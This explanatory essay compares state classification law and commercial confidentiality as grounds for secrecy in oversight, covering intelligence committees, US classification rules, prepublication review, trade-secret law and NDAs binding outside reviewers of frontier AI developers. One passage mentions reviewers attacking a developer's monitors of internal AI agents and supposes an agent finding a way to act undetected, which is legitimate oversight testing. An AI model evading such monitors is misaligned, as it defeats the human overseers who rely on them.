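# Commercial confidentiality and state classification as legal bases for secrecy in AI oversight

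## State secrets, company secrets and the people who review them

People who check powerful organisations withhold what they learn from the public on two main legal grounds, state classification and commercial confidentiality. Classification binds those who oversee intelligence agencies. Under it, a government formally marks information as secret because its release would damage national security. Commercial confidentiality protects information that a company has and its rivals lack. It binds outsiders who examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These outsiders see secret material because the developer agrees to show it, usually under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises not to reveal the information or use it beyond an agreed purpose.

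State secrecy and company secrecy can look alike in published reports. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), a group of parliamentarians who oversee the country's spy agencies, prints three asterisks wherever it has had to remove text. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, prints a short notice on whether the developer removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Either way, the public gets a judgment without some of the evidence for it. Comparing the two means asking who decided to withhold that evidence, under what law, and in whose interest.

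The *Justice and Security Act 2013* sets most of the ISC's confidentiality rules. The Committee must send each report to the Prime Minister before it goes to Parliament, and must leave out anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting the Committee, considers prejudicial to the agencies' continued work. METR's confidentiality rules can change from one engagement to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically give outsiders access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

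How much the public loses from secrecy depends on how far people can trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues think that many details of AI systems should often stay confidential, and that independent experts can vouch for what outsiders cannot see, much as financial auditors do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" before the science can support it. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply and readers have to take their judgment on trust. One recent case supports her view. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had, in METR's words, "multiple plausible interpretations".

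### The overseers

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), as well as the intelligence work of the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. It has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and the Houses appoint them. Ministers may not serve. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that members routinely see highly classified material and fall under section 1(1)(b) of the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for them to disclose intelligence information without authority.

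The Committee also has a role in redactions made by others. In November 2026 Catherine Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, wrote to its chair about papers on Lord Mandelson that the House of Commons had demanded from the government. Little (2026) wrote that cuts to protect national security or international relations would mean a referral to the ISC, while the government held back other papers because the Metropolitan Police had asked for time to finish an investigation. So the government can keep parts of a single batch of documents secret for different reasons, with a different body responsible for each.

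In the United States, the House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee. The intelligence agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing from inside the agency and report to both its head and Congress. Staff of the committees and the inspectors general need a security clearance, which is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information. Members of Congress get access because of the office they hold.

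### The reviewers

A reviewer is an outside person or body that assesses a frontier developer's models or safety practices using non-public information. Much of this work depends on the developers' cooperation. METR, for example, lists fifteen reports on its evaluations of models since March 2023, twelve of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could evaluate without permission because their Chinese developers let anyone download them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

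Among the more specialised private reviewers, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's members are therefore embedded evaluators, meaning reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

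The UK and US governments have their own reviewers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Their staff work for the state, but they have gained access to unreleased models through agreements with developers, so in this respect they are closer to METR than to the ISC.

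Reviewers' contracts differ most visibly in what they let the developer do to a finished review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an approval right, which let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later about another section of the same document, METR described only a redaction right, which let Anthropic remove non-public information but not block the rest. Both reviews open with a redaction statement, in which the reviewer tells readers whether the developer removed material and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

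METR's handling of secrets looks much like a government's. METR (2026) has described six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New hires undergo background and reference checks and practise deflecting awkward questions. None of this has the force of classification law, because METR wrote the levels itself and an employer's background check is not a security clearance.

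### What developers keep back, and why

Developers keep secret their training methods, the amount of computing power they use for training, and the unreleased models they use internally. They also keep secret their records of incidents in which their own AI agents misbehaved, and the details of the security and monitoring meant to stop such agents or outside attackers. Reviewers now see a fair amount of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave reviewers access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

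Developers usually defend secrecy by saying that publication could help either competitors or people who want to do harm, such as criminals or hostile states. The risk of harm is why they withhold details of how a model might assist with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic gives both reasons, and treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. No developer cites embarrassment, but it is an obvious motive, because companies have little wish to publicise failed safeguards or broken promises.

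Several of these reasons often apply to the same fact. METR has run exercises in which it attacks the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Suppose such an exercise finds a way for an agent to act undetected. Publishing the method could help attackers and show competitors how Anthropic deploys its agents, and the company would have to admit that its monitor had a flaw. Each of these is a reason to remove the passage, and a reader who sees only the gap cannot tell which one led to the removal.

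The factor by which AI speeds up a developer's own research may be a real example, because rivals and hostile states could both plan around it. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the factor below two in its public risk report of August 2026 but allowed in the private version that it might be higher.

Labelling redactions with reasons helps somewhat, if someone who has read the hidden text can check the labels. Anthropic gave METR the full version of an earlier report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or that of others. The public version had five redactions, four attributed to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers broadly accepted the labels but disagreed slightly with two. They thought one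 of the four intellectual property redactions covered material that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. They also judged that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The stakes were low, since none of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions, but even a careful developer and a friendly reviewer classified the reasons slightly differently.

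State secrets law is stricter, at least on paper, about the reasons for withholding information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, forbids US officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee requires an agency requesting a redaction to show how publication would cause damage. METR's two reviews of November 2026 had no comparable test. In both, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is broad enough to cover redactions made to prevent harm, restrain competition or avoid embarrassment.

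### The two legal bases compared

Companies can protect their secrets under statute as well as by contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court over misuse. It also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. American penalties for disclosing state secrets come mainly from the Espionage Act of 1917. The table lists the main terms for Britain and the United States but omits many exceptions.

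| | State classification | Commercial confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secret | The government | The developer |
| Source of the duty | Statute or executive order | NDA and trade-secret law |
| Right of access | Statutory, with exceptions | None without the developer's consent |
| Permitted grounds for secrecy | Damage to national security or agencies' work | Whatever the contract covers |
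| Time limit | 25 years by default (US); none fixed for ISC redactions | Contract term, or while the secret lasts |
| Appeal | Prime Minister decides (UK); interagency panel (US) | Negotiation with the developer |
| Penalty | Prison: up to two years (UK, 1989 Act), ten or more (US) | Damages, injunction, lost access; prison for theft |
| Lawful exits | Inspectors general, intelligence committees (US) | Confidential report to an official or lawyer (US) |

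People usually read a comparison like this as showing that the commercial basis is weaker. A developer picks its reviewers, decides what they see and, under many contracts, has a say in what they publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer's consent to share information with a reviewer does not extend to anyone else. For example, on 4 December 2026 Anthropic declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's assessment. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) gives Anthropic's reason as "highly commercially sensitive" information.

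The claim is plausible, but it has to be tested row by row, because a statutory right can be weaker than it looks. On access, the *Justice and Security Act 2013* requires the head of an agency either to provide the information the ISC requests or to tell the Committee that a minister has decided to withhold it. The Committee's position is weaker still for particular operations. It may look into one only if the Prime Minister agrees that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if it limits itself to information that the agencies or departments volunteer. That last route depends on consent, which puts the Committee in a position close to METR's.

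A statute also does not guarantee an overseer the means to do its work. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) has complained that its staff and resources are controlled by the Cabinet Office, substantial parts of which it oversees. In its annual report it wrote that short resources and gaps in its remit had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. There was no Committee from the dissolution of Parliament in May 2024 until December. The Committee's report on international intelligence partnerships also took more than two years to come out because the government was slow to deal with it. By contrast, METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report within weeks of receiving the text, after putting more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and getting answers.

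Regulators can also see a company's secrets without its consent. Bank examiners, for example, routinely read commercially sensitive files. A statute gives them the right to see the files, so a bank cannot refuse them access because it dislikes their last report. The law also forbids examiners to pass on what they learn. This legal duty of secrecy, which applies to regulators and inspectors who receive private information, is known as statutory confidentiality.

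## How classification law binds intelligence overseers

The main American rules on state secrets come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), not from Congress, and any later President can rewrite the order. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) named it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO is the part of the National Archives that checks how agencies classify information.

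### Who may classify, and why

An official needs "original classification authority" to classify information for the first time. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing. Under the order, the government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must concern one of eight subjects, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

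Classification rarely applies to a frontier developer's secrets because of the condition about ownership or control. The eight subjects include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could easily cover a new way of training AI models. But if a company developed the method with its own money and staff, the government normally neither owns nor controls the information.

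The level of classification depends on the damage expected from disclosure: damage for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), ISOO counted 1,661 officials with original classification authority, almost all at the upper two levels. Many more people apply markings through derivative classification, in which anyone with a clearance who quotes or summarises a classified document carries its marking over to the new one. They do not have to describe any damage. Four of the five agencies that ISOO inspected that year had few or no originally classified documents but many derivative ones.

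Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. This rule is weak because it depends on the official's motive. For example, a memo about an illegal wiretap will usually also describe how the wiretap works. An official who classifies the memo to protect the method has not broken section 1.7, even if this hides the crime.

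### How long a secret lasts

Under the order, no information may stay classified indefinitely. The classifier must name a date or event that ends the classification. If she cannot determine one, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

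The exceptions are broad, however. Agency heads can exempt nine categories of information from declassification at 25 years, including anything that would reveal a human source or impair an intelligence method still in use. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for 75 years, or longer if an appeals panel agrees.

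Outsiders can ask for an earlier review. As the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains, any US citizen, permanent resident or organisation can require an agency to reconsider the classification of a particular document. The agency then has a year to answer and 180 days to decide an internal appeal, according to *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026). If it refuses or misses a deadline, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which includes members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives and the intelligence and national security leadership. The panel's rulings bind every agency, and only the President can overturn them. Insiders who think something is wrongly classified can also appeal to the panel, and the order forbids agencies to punish them for doing so.

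An agency head may release information that still meets the standards for classification if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage it would cause. The decision is discretionary, and the order gives nobody a right to challenge a refusal in court.

### Clearance, contract and criminal law

An inspector general's investigator or a committee staffer also needs access to classified information. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), a provision dating from 1994, requires the President to set access rules that bind the executive branch. Under those rules, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that her work requires the particular information. The need-to-know test gives an agency some room to withhold a file even from a cleared investigator.

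The agreement is Standard Form 312, the U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. It is an ordinary contract in which the signer accepts duties in exchange for access to classified information. She promises never to reveal classified information unless she has verified that the recipient may receive it or she has written permission. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an official before disclosing it. She signs over to the government any royalties from a disclosure that breaks the agreement, and acknowledges that the government may ask a court to stop publication. These duties last for life unless the government releases her in writing. The form does not change her existing legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

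State secrecy, like a private reviewer's secrecy, therefore rests partly on consent and contract, but a breach of state secrecy can also be a crime. In Title 18 of the U.S. Code, section 793, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, contains the core of the Espionage Act. Section 798 protects codes and intercepted communications, and section 1924 is *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023).

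| Section of Title 18 | Main conduct covered | Maximum prison term | Exception for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 | Wilfully passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it, or losing it through gross negligence | 10 years | None in the text |
| 798 | Wilfully disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years | Information given to a committee on lawful demand |
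| 1924 | Knowingly removing classified documents to keep them in an unauthorised place | 5 years (1 year before 2018) | Documents provided to Congress |

Section 793 predates the modern classification system and does not mention classification. A prosecutor has to prove that the information related to the national defence, and a classification marking is not enough to prove this. The prosecutor may therefore have to argue in court about why a secret is important, which may do more harm than the original disclosure. Section 794 carries life imprisonment or death, but it covers people who pass defence information to a foreign government, not an overseer who goes to the newspapers.

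A contract is easier to enforce. The government has to show only that the person made a promise and broke it.

### Prepublication review

The courts defined the reach of such a promise in two cases about former CIA officers. Victor Marchetti had signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA. After he resigned, the CIA learned that he was planning a magazine article and a book about the agency, and asked a court to intervene. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court ordered him to submit anything he wrote about the agency before publishing it. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but those newspapers had not promised the government secrecy.

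The court allowed the CIA to block only classified information that the government had not already officially disclosed, and required it to respond within 30 days. The judges declined to consider whether the classification itself was justified. A later ruling in the same dispute allowed courts to consider that question, but with a presumption in the government's favour. The CIA first demanded 339 cuts to the book and gave up about half of them in negotiation. The publisher left blank spaces for the 168 that remained.

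The Supreme Court went further in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst in Saigon, had published *Decent Interval*, an angry account of the American evacuation, in 1977 without submitting it for review. The government did not allege that the book contained classified material, and it accepted that he had a general right to publish unclassified information. The Court still ruled against him, six to three and without hearing oral argument. It ordered him to hand over all his profits from the book and to submit future writing about the agency for review.

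Snepp breached his agreement by failing to seek the agency's review before publishing. The majority reasoned that an officer cannot always judge which details will do harm, and that foreign sources will stop talking to an agency that cannot guarantee confidentiality. It considered taking his profits a fitting remedy for a breach of trust, and more reliable than asking a jury to set damages. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the agreement existed to protect classified information, so if Snepp had revealed none, the agency had not lost what it had bargained for.

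The majority's view seems hard to reconcile with the idea that classification law restricts only genuine secrets. A person under a duty like Snepp's can lose her earnings from a book she was entitled to publish, just for not waiting for permission. Under Standard Form 312, the government receives royalties only from disclosures of classified information, and there is no general duty to submit manuscripts. The CIA's own agreement does impose that duty, as does the separate form that people sign for access to especially sensitive intelligence programmes. Five former officials challenged the review system as too vague and too slow, but the appeals court that had ruled against Marchetti rejected their case in 2021.

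An investigator who leaves the CIA inspector general's office and writes about what she found there must submit the manuscript for review to the CIA, whose conduct she was investigating. The reviewers may remove only classified information, but they control how long the review takes.

### Why members of Congress are different

Members of Congress do not go through vetting or sign Standard Form 312. The constitutional reasoning is that if the executive branch could decide which legislators were trustworthy, it could choose its own overseers. House members do swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as House rules allow, but they swear it to the House rather than to the executive branch.

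Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress may not be questioned outside Congress about their speech or debate in either chamber. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers and put the rest into the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court held that neither he nor the aide who helped him could be prosecuted for this, but that the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book. A senator may therefore reveal a top-secret programme on the Senate floor without risk of prison, but the clause would not protect a senator who emailed the same information to a journalist.

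The Senate can still punish a senator who discloses classified information. Senate Resolution 400, which set up its intelligence committee in 1976, forbids members to do so outside the committee's procedures. The ethics committee investigates breaches and can recommend censure, removal from the intelligence committee or expulsion. Staff lack a senator's legal protection when they act on their own, and they must agree in writing and under oath to follow the committee's security rules, even after they leave.

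According to the Congressional Research Service, section 8 of the same resolution lets the committee vote to publish classified information when it judges that disclosure would serve the public interest. Few oversight bodies anywhere have this power. The committee first consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the President, who has five days to object in writing and explain why national security matters more. If he objects, the full Senate debates the question in closed session and can approve publication, refuse it or send the matter back to the committee for a final decision. The House committee has a similar power, but if the House does not support disclosure, the matter goes back to the committee for further review.

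The Senate therefore has the formal power to overrule a President who wants to keep information classified, but it has not done so. The House committee used its version of the procedure in January 2018 to release a memo by its Republican majority about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but President Trump supported publication and declassified the memo himself. The power may still have some effect as a threat in negotiations, though that is hard to measure.

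### Britain's committee

British law gives the ISC a stronger right to information than its critics sometimes suggest, but a weaker right to publish than the US Senate has. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* limits the grounds on which a minister can refuse the Committee's requests. The minister may withhold information about sources, methods or particular operations, or information from a foreign government that objects to sharing it, but only after also concluding that national security requires keeping it from the Committee.

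The other permitted ground is looser. A minister may withhold anything he would think it proper to refuse to an ordinary House of Commons committee, as long as his reasons are not limited to national security. Those committees have no statutory right to government papers, so this ground gives ministers back some of their usual discretion in a system that Parliament designed to be stricter. The Committee cannot appeal the decision.

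A right to see documents also does not guarantee a right to question people. When the Intelligence and Security Committee investigated Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after 2001, it wanted to interview officers who had been involved. The government would not allow it, and the Committee ended the inquiry early. In 2018 it published what it had found and said it could not give a full account.

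The Prime Minister makes the final decision on what the Committee can publish. The Act requires the Committee to state in each report whether he has excluded anything. The Committee may also send him a separate report on the excluded matter, so it can still press secret findings on the government. But the Act sets no deadline for clearing a report. Boris Johnson received the Committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019, and it was published in July 2020, after a general election and a long wait for a new committee.

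ISC members also face criminal law more directly than their American counterparts. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, ordinary officials who disclose information about security or intelligence commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. That condition does not apply to intelligence officers or to people the government has formally notified that they are subject to the same rule. ISC members fall under this stricter rule, so an unauthorised disclosure can be a crime regardless of how the information is marked or whether disclosing it causes harm. In 2002, the House of Lords confirmed in the case of former MI5 officer David Shayler that the Act allows no public interest defence. The Attorney General must consent to a prosecution.

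ISC members probably have one protection similar to a senator's. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings. A Commons committee concluded shortly before the Second World War that this protection covers official secrets, but no ISC member has tested it.

### Tracing an unlawful programme

Suppose a senator on the intelligence committee comes to believe that an agency is collecting Americans' phone records without legal authority. By statute, the President must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and ensure that they promptly hear of any illegal intelligence activity. But the agencies' duty to share details is subject to "due regard" for sensitive sources and methods, and the President may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The senator might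 therefore learn of the programme late or only in outline. The agency also won't report the programme as illegal if it considers it lawful.

A legislator on an intelligence committee who learns of a classified programme can discuss it with committee colleagues and cleared staff, question the agency in closed session, write to the Attorney General and ask the agency's inspector general to investigate. She can also try to end the programme's funding or change the law, although most of the colleagues whose votes she needs will not know why she is asking. She cannot show the classified papers to an outside lawyer or to the people whose records the agency has collected.

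Overseers find it harder to publish classified information than to see it. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law in a way that would alarm Americans, but they could not describe the interpretation, so readers could not judge whether they were right. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this. Neither senator had revealed the programme on the Senate floor, although both had seen the evidence and had immunity for anything they said there.

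The senator in the example could also ask her committee to seek declassification, as it did for its investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. In April 2014 the committee voted to send its summary to the executive branch for declassification. It then argued about redactions for eight months before publishing about 500 pages. The full report, of more than 6,700 pages, remained classified. The committee could have tried section 8 but chose to negotiate, which at least produced a document that the agencies had cleared.

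A committee staffer who makes the same discovery is in a much worse position. She can tell the senators she works for. If they do nothing, she can use the protected channels for reporting wrongdoing, but she has no immunity if she goes to the press. If she later writes a book about the episode, it could be subject to the kind of prepublication review requirement that was enforced against Snepp.

If the programme is still running, the ISC may not be able to investigate it as a particular operation without the Prime Minister's agreement. The Committee can still examine the policy behind the programme and report its view of the law to the Prime Minister in full. It can also include in its public report a conclusion that the programme lacks a legal basis, but the Prime Minister can remove that sentence. The public would then see asterisks and could not tell whether they covered a technical detail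 or the main finding.

### Whether the limits prevent overclassification

All these rules assume that the classified material needs protection. Overclassification means marking information as secret, or at too high a level, when the rules do not justify it. It harms oversight because the overseer has to treat an embarrassing memo with the same care as the name of a spy.

The evidence is patchy but mostly discouraging. ISOO examined 161 classified documents in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and a badly labelled document may still warrant classification. The agencies' classification guides, which tell staff what to mark and why, seem more worrying. Eight of the nine that ISOO reviewed were deficient, and three either lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency,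 the training on derivative classification omitted some required material on section 1.7. Staff who have not learned which motives the order forbids are unlikely to notice when a colleague classifies information for one of them.

Appeals are a more direct test, because a panel reviews whether particular information needs protection. In the same year the appeals panel ruled on 33 documents. It declassified 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven. The share at least partly declassified, about four-fifths, cannot be generalized to all American secrets, because requesters choose documents they think they can get released, and many of these were old. One set concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961 and may have been rightly secret at the time. Still, the figures show that agencies go on defending secrets after the reason for them has gone.

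They can do so for a long time, because the panel is slow. It decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, the queue would take fifty years to clear. In August 2026 the queue still held over 1,200 cases, and ISOO attributed more than half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. New procedures let the panel send such cases back to the agency, which gets up to another year to answer.

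Insiders rarely appeal to the panel. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received only one challenge from an authorised holder of classified information, who worked at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Agencies may settle other challenges internally, so the total may be higher. Still, millions of Americans hold clearances, and it would be surprising if so few of them had seen a document that should not have been classified.

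The incentives probably matter more than the wording of the rules. An official who discloses a real secret can go to prison for ten years, while one who classifies too much faces at most administrative punishment under the order, up to dismissal, and only if someone notices. Congress tried to reduce overclassification with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Fifteen years later, ISOO's director was still telling the President about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The volume of classified information is also growing, at least at the Defense Department. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the department introduced a new system in November 2026 to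 help manage it.

Classification can prevent even a body that Congress creates to investigate the agencies from publishing some of its own work. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, wrote a 7,000-word summary of what the President's daily intelligence briefings had contained about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. It also produced 17 transcripts of interviews with the President, the Vice President, senior officials and experts. The commission wanted these documents made public, and its chair, Thomas Kean, later said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on such releases, was still recommending that the summary and transcripts be declassified in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

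## How contracts and trade-secret law bind AI safety reviewers

*Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) notes that no public authority registers or examines trade secrets, and that the protection has no fixed end. The company treats the information as secret, and unless someone sues, no court decides whether it qualifies. A reviewer who has signed an NDA has duties under both the contract and trade-secret law. The contract usually covers more information, while trade-secret law carries heavier penalties.

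### What counts as a trade secret

Under Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out by legitimate means.

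Developers ask even friendly reviewers to sign an NDA partly because trade-secret law requires them to take reasonable measures to keep their information secret. A company that showed outsiders its training methods without an NDA could struggle to prove later that it had protected them.

Economic value is a harder test for safety reviewers' findings to meet. A training method that rivals lack clearly passes. A measurement of an unreleased model's capabilities probably passes too, since rivals could learn from it what is achievable and how far ahead the developer is. A record of broken safety promises is more doubtful, because hiding it mainly helps the developer avoid bad publicity. Still, the statute refers to people who could profit from the "disclosure or use" of the information, and a rival could win customers by publicising the record.

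In 2016, Congress changed the value test for trade secrets so that it depends on whether people who could profit from the information know it, rather than whether the public does. A technique that every frontier developer already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

A reviewer can also reveal a trade secret in a passage made up entirely of public facts. The American definition includes compilations, and Dubey explains that European law likewise protects a secret combination of individually well-known elements. An account of which published techniques a developer uses, and in what order, could qualify.

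The European definition is otherwise close to the American one. Germany also requires the owner to have a legitimate interest in secrecy, according to the *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. This requirement could make it harder for a company to claim evidence of its own wrongdoing as a trade secret.

### When disclosure becomes misappropriation

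The owner of a trade secret has no monopoly on the information. Under American law, anyone may discover it independently or work it out by taking a product apart. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) also lets people test a publicly available product, unless they have accepted a valid duty not to. So a researcher who finds a flaw by testing a released model has not misappropriated a trade secret under either law, though the developer's terms of use may restrict her separately.

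American trade-secret law prohibits obtaining a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or electronic espionage. It also prohibits people from disclosing or using a secret without consent when they know, or should know, that they received it under a duty of secrecy. A reviewer normally has permission to see a developer's secrets, so her legal risk comes from what she does with them afterwards. She would misappropriate a trade secret by publishing it or by using it to advise another developer.

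People who never agreed to keep a trade secret confidential can also be liable. A journalist who publishes a trade secret, knowing that her source broke an NDA to reveal it, meets the statutory definition of misappropriation. American judges have disagreed about whether the Constitution allows a court to stop her from publishing.

### What a developer can sue for

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court order someone not to disclose a trade secret, but the order may not prevent her from taking a new job. It can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse the secret, and merely knowing the secret is not enough. This protects a reviewer who later goes to work for a rival developer.

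The court can also award money for the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment (what the other side gained from the secret) that the loss does not already include, or it can set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add legal fees and exemplary damages of up to twice that award. Because exemplary damages are added to the original award, a $1 million loss could lead to an award of $3 million plus fees. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

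A developer's damages from a safety report would be hard to calculate. A nonprofit reviewer gains little money from publishing, so the developer would have to prove its own loss. Some customers might leave because a rival had copied what the report revealed, and others because the report had convinced them that the model was dangerous. The Act gives no method for separating these losses. A court can also order a developer that sues in bad faith to pay the reviewer's legal fees.

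The most drastic civil remedy is seizure without warning. The Act, as published in WIPO's database of national laws, lets a court in extraordinary circumstances send federal officers to seize property to stop a secret from spreading. The owner must show that the person would probably evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. An established reviewer with an office and a reputation is an unlikely target. A hearing must normally follow within seven days of the seizure order.

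British courts rely mainly on the older law of breach of confidence, alongside the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018. Before making a temporary order against disclosure under the regulations, a court must take account of the public interest and fundamental rights where appropriate. American judges also weigh the public interest, but under the general rules for injunctions.

### Commercial secrets and criminal law

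Leaking a company's secrets, like leaking state secrets, can be a crime and not just a breach of contract. Theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime in the United States since 1996. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for the main Espionage Act offence.

| Offence | Intent or knowledge required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1831 (economic espionage) | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent connected to it | 15 years |
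| US, section 1832 (theft of trade secrets) | Intending to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years |
| UK, National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the conduct is unauthorised, and acting for a foreign power or to benefit one | 14 years |
| Germany, Trade Secrets Act, section 23 | Acting to help a competitor, to benefit oneself or a third party, or to harm the owner | 2, 3 or 5 years, depending on the act |

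Both American offences also cover copying or receiving a secret, as well as attempts and conspiracies. An organisation convicted under section 1832 can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. The fine could be very large if the secret is a frontier developer's training methods.

For most reviewers, the intent requirements matter more than the maximum prison terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that section 1832 requires the thief to know that the owner will suffer and someone else will benefit. A reviewer who sells a training method to a rival clearly meets this requirement. A reviewer who publishes a dangerous test result because she thinks people should know would be much harder to convict. She knows that publication will hurt the developer, but the prosecutor would also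 have to prove that she meant somebody to profit from the secret. If the result is not a trade secret, section 1832 does not apply, and breaking an NDA is not in itself a crime. Intent requirements like these do not protect a member of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, because her motive is irrelevant.

German law is stricter as written, since intent to harm the owner is enough to make disclosing a trade secret a crime. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, notes that even an attempt is punishable. However, Germany exempts disclosures that reveal misconduct and are likely to protect the public interest. The EU directive leaves criminal penalties to the member states, whose rules differ.

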